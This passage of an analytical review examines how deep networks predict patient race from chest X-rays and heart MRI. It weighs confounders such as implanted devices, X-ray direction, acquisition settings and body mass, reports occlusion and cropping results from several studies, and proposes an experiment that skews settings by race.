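These AUCs are for separating Black from White patients. The grey-level scores vary without a clear pattern, and one fell to 0.40, below chance, for separating Black patients from all others. The grey-level scores are therefore a poor basis for conclusions about voltage or exposure.

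The whole-image scores are so high that the three settings could make almost no difference to them. Repeated X-rays of the same patient might have inflated these scores, because the article describes a random split of the data without saying that each patient's images were kept in the same subset. But Gichoya and colleagues, whose external tests cannot have this problem, also found that networks still predicted race well when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. Body mass is also an unlikely explanation, because the networks that recognised race so well in Burns and colleagues' data assigned patients to the right BMI category less than half the time.

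For *RadDiff* (January 2026), researchers trained a classifier on 5,000 X-rays from each of three race groups, and it reached about 75% accuracy. They then selected images it had confidently classified as White or Asian and had their system describe how the two sets differed. The White set more often showed devices such as implanted drug ports, with the tip of the tube in a particular position. Seven of the ten leading differences for the Asian set described normal findings. The study did not change the training data or the images.

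A device is a binary confounder because it is either present in an X-ray or absent. If ports appeared in 20% of one group's X-rays and 10% of the other's, a classifier that detected every port and used nothing else would have an AUC of 0.55. *RadDiff* reports which differences stand out, but it doesn't give the percentage of each group's X-rays that show a device, which this calculation requires. The researchers could test their suspicion by erasing the devices from the images or by selecting only patients without devices.

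### Where in the picture the information is

If the cues came from a label in one corner or from a single organ, covering that region should lower the score. Banerjee and colleagues divided MIMIC images into nine squares and trained networks to recognise White patients with one square blacked out. The AUC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. They also trained networks on a single enlarged square:

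| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A marker in a corner can't explain this pattern, because the top centre is as informative as the corners. The top row normally shows the neck, the collarbones and the upper ribs. A network trained on whole images predicted race better when the team hid the lungs in the test X-rays (0.85 to 0.87) than when they left only the lungs visible (0.68 to 0.74).

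*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* lists features that accompany a higher predicted probability that a patient is Black: more conspicuous bones, collarbones that sit lower relative to the top of the lungs, and a smaller upper lung. It also compares images in which these features are stronger or weaker. Denser bones would be more conspicuous. The position of the collarbones may depend partly on how a patient stands or lies, so even an anatomical cue can reflect how staff took the picture. The paper's panel of experts also warns that the findings may reflect structural bias and differences in behaviour.

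Bone can't be the only source of information the networks use to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues limited the brightness of the images to 60%, which removes most of the contrast in bone, and retrained the networks. The AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC and 0.945 on CheXpert. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't check how much bone remained visible.

Sutariya and Petersen also changed the images, in both training and testing, and kept the selection of patients the same. They trained networks on MIMIC to detect disease and then trained a new classifier to predict race from the networks' features. They compared whole images with three alternatives, which were to black out everything outside the lungs, to crop the image to a box around the lungs, or to enhance local contrast:

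| Image | Race, MIMIC | Race, CheXpert | Disease, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Lungs only | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Enhanced contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

The race scores are low because the features come from a network trained to detect disease, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a network trained on race would do. Within MIMIC, removing the area around the lungs had almost no effect. At the other hospital it lowered the race score, which suggests that some of the cues that carry over between hospitals lie outside the lungs. Changing the contrast had no effect at either hospital, which is mild evidence that local contrast is not an important cue.

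Lee and colleagues changed both the selection of participants and the images in their heart-MRI study, and got a similar result. Accuracy fell from 96% to 55% when they cropped the images tightly around the heart. All the scans came from one scanner in Cheadle, England, so differences between scanners can't explain the 96% accuracy.

Two other confounders, scan year and image artefacts, could explain the network's race predictions. By chance, the White participants were scanned in earlier years than the Black participants. The network often focused on image artefacts, which may have changed over time as the scanning procedure was slightly altered. The team matched participants on scan year only when repeating a different experiment, in which networks outline the heart, and found no effect. They don't report race prediction with scan year matched.

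They matched the groups on body mass and age, and report that the accuracy of race prediction fell from 96% to 55.4%. A fall that large would mean that differences in build explain nearly everything the network had learned. But body mass differed by only about a third of a standard deviation between the groups, enough to classify about 57% of people correctly, so matching on it should not reduce accuracy that much. The figure of 55.4% is also identical to the one for cropped images, so the matched test may have used cropped images, or the article may have given the wrong number. For X-rays, body mass is an unlikely explanation because the scores within BMI groups were 0.89 or above.

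### A sweep of acquisition settings

Holding a setting constant shows whether a network can predict race without it. To learn whether the network would also use the setting, researchers would have to skew it by race in the training data, as the ultrasound team did with sex and age. Burns and colleagues matched machine, voltage and exposure across racial groups but did not skew any of them, and neither of the two 2026 papers varied how strongly a setting correlated with race.

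There are enough X-rays for such an experiment. The table of views in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* has these counts:

| | Front to back | Back to front |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16,015 | 7,232 |
| White | 79,752 | 25,292 |

At b = 1, the training set could contain 7,232 back-to-front X-rays of Black patients and 7,232 front-to-back X-rays of White patients, for a total of 14,464. The matched set of the same size would have 3,616 X-rays for each of the four combinations of race and X-ray direction.

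An AUC that starts near 0.95 has little room to rise, so a rising curve would not be very informative here. A reversed test set would be much more informative, because a network that had learned only to recognise the view would have an AUC close to zero on it, while one that did not use the view would stay near 0.95.

Processing settings allow a cleaner design because researchers can apply them after the X-rays are taken. They could process 80% of the Black patients' images with one brightness curve and 80% of the White patients' images with another, choosing the patients at random. The setting would then correlate with race at a known strength but have no link to age, illness or ward. Researchers can't guarantee this by selecting from existing X-rays.

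Such an experiment would show how readily networks use a setting, but not how much the settings contribute to the scores in the original data. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to match on all the recorded settings, age, sex and diagnoses together, and retrain. They would also have to train on an unmatched set of the same size to tell whether a fall like the one to 0.75 came from the matching or from having less training data.
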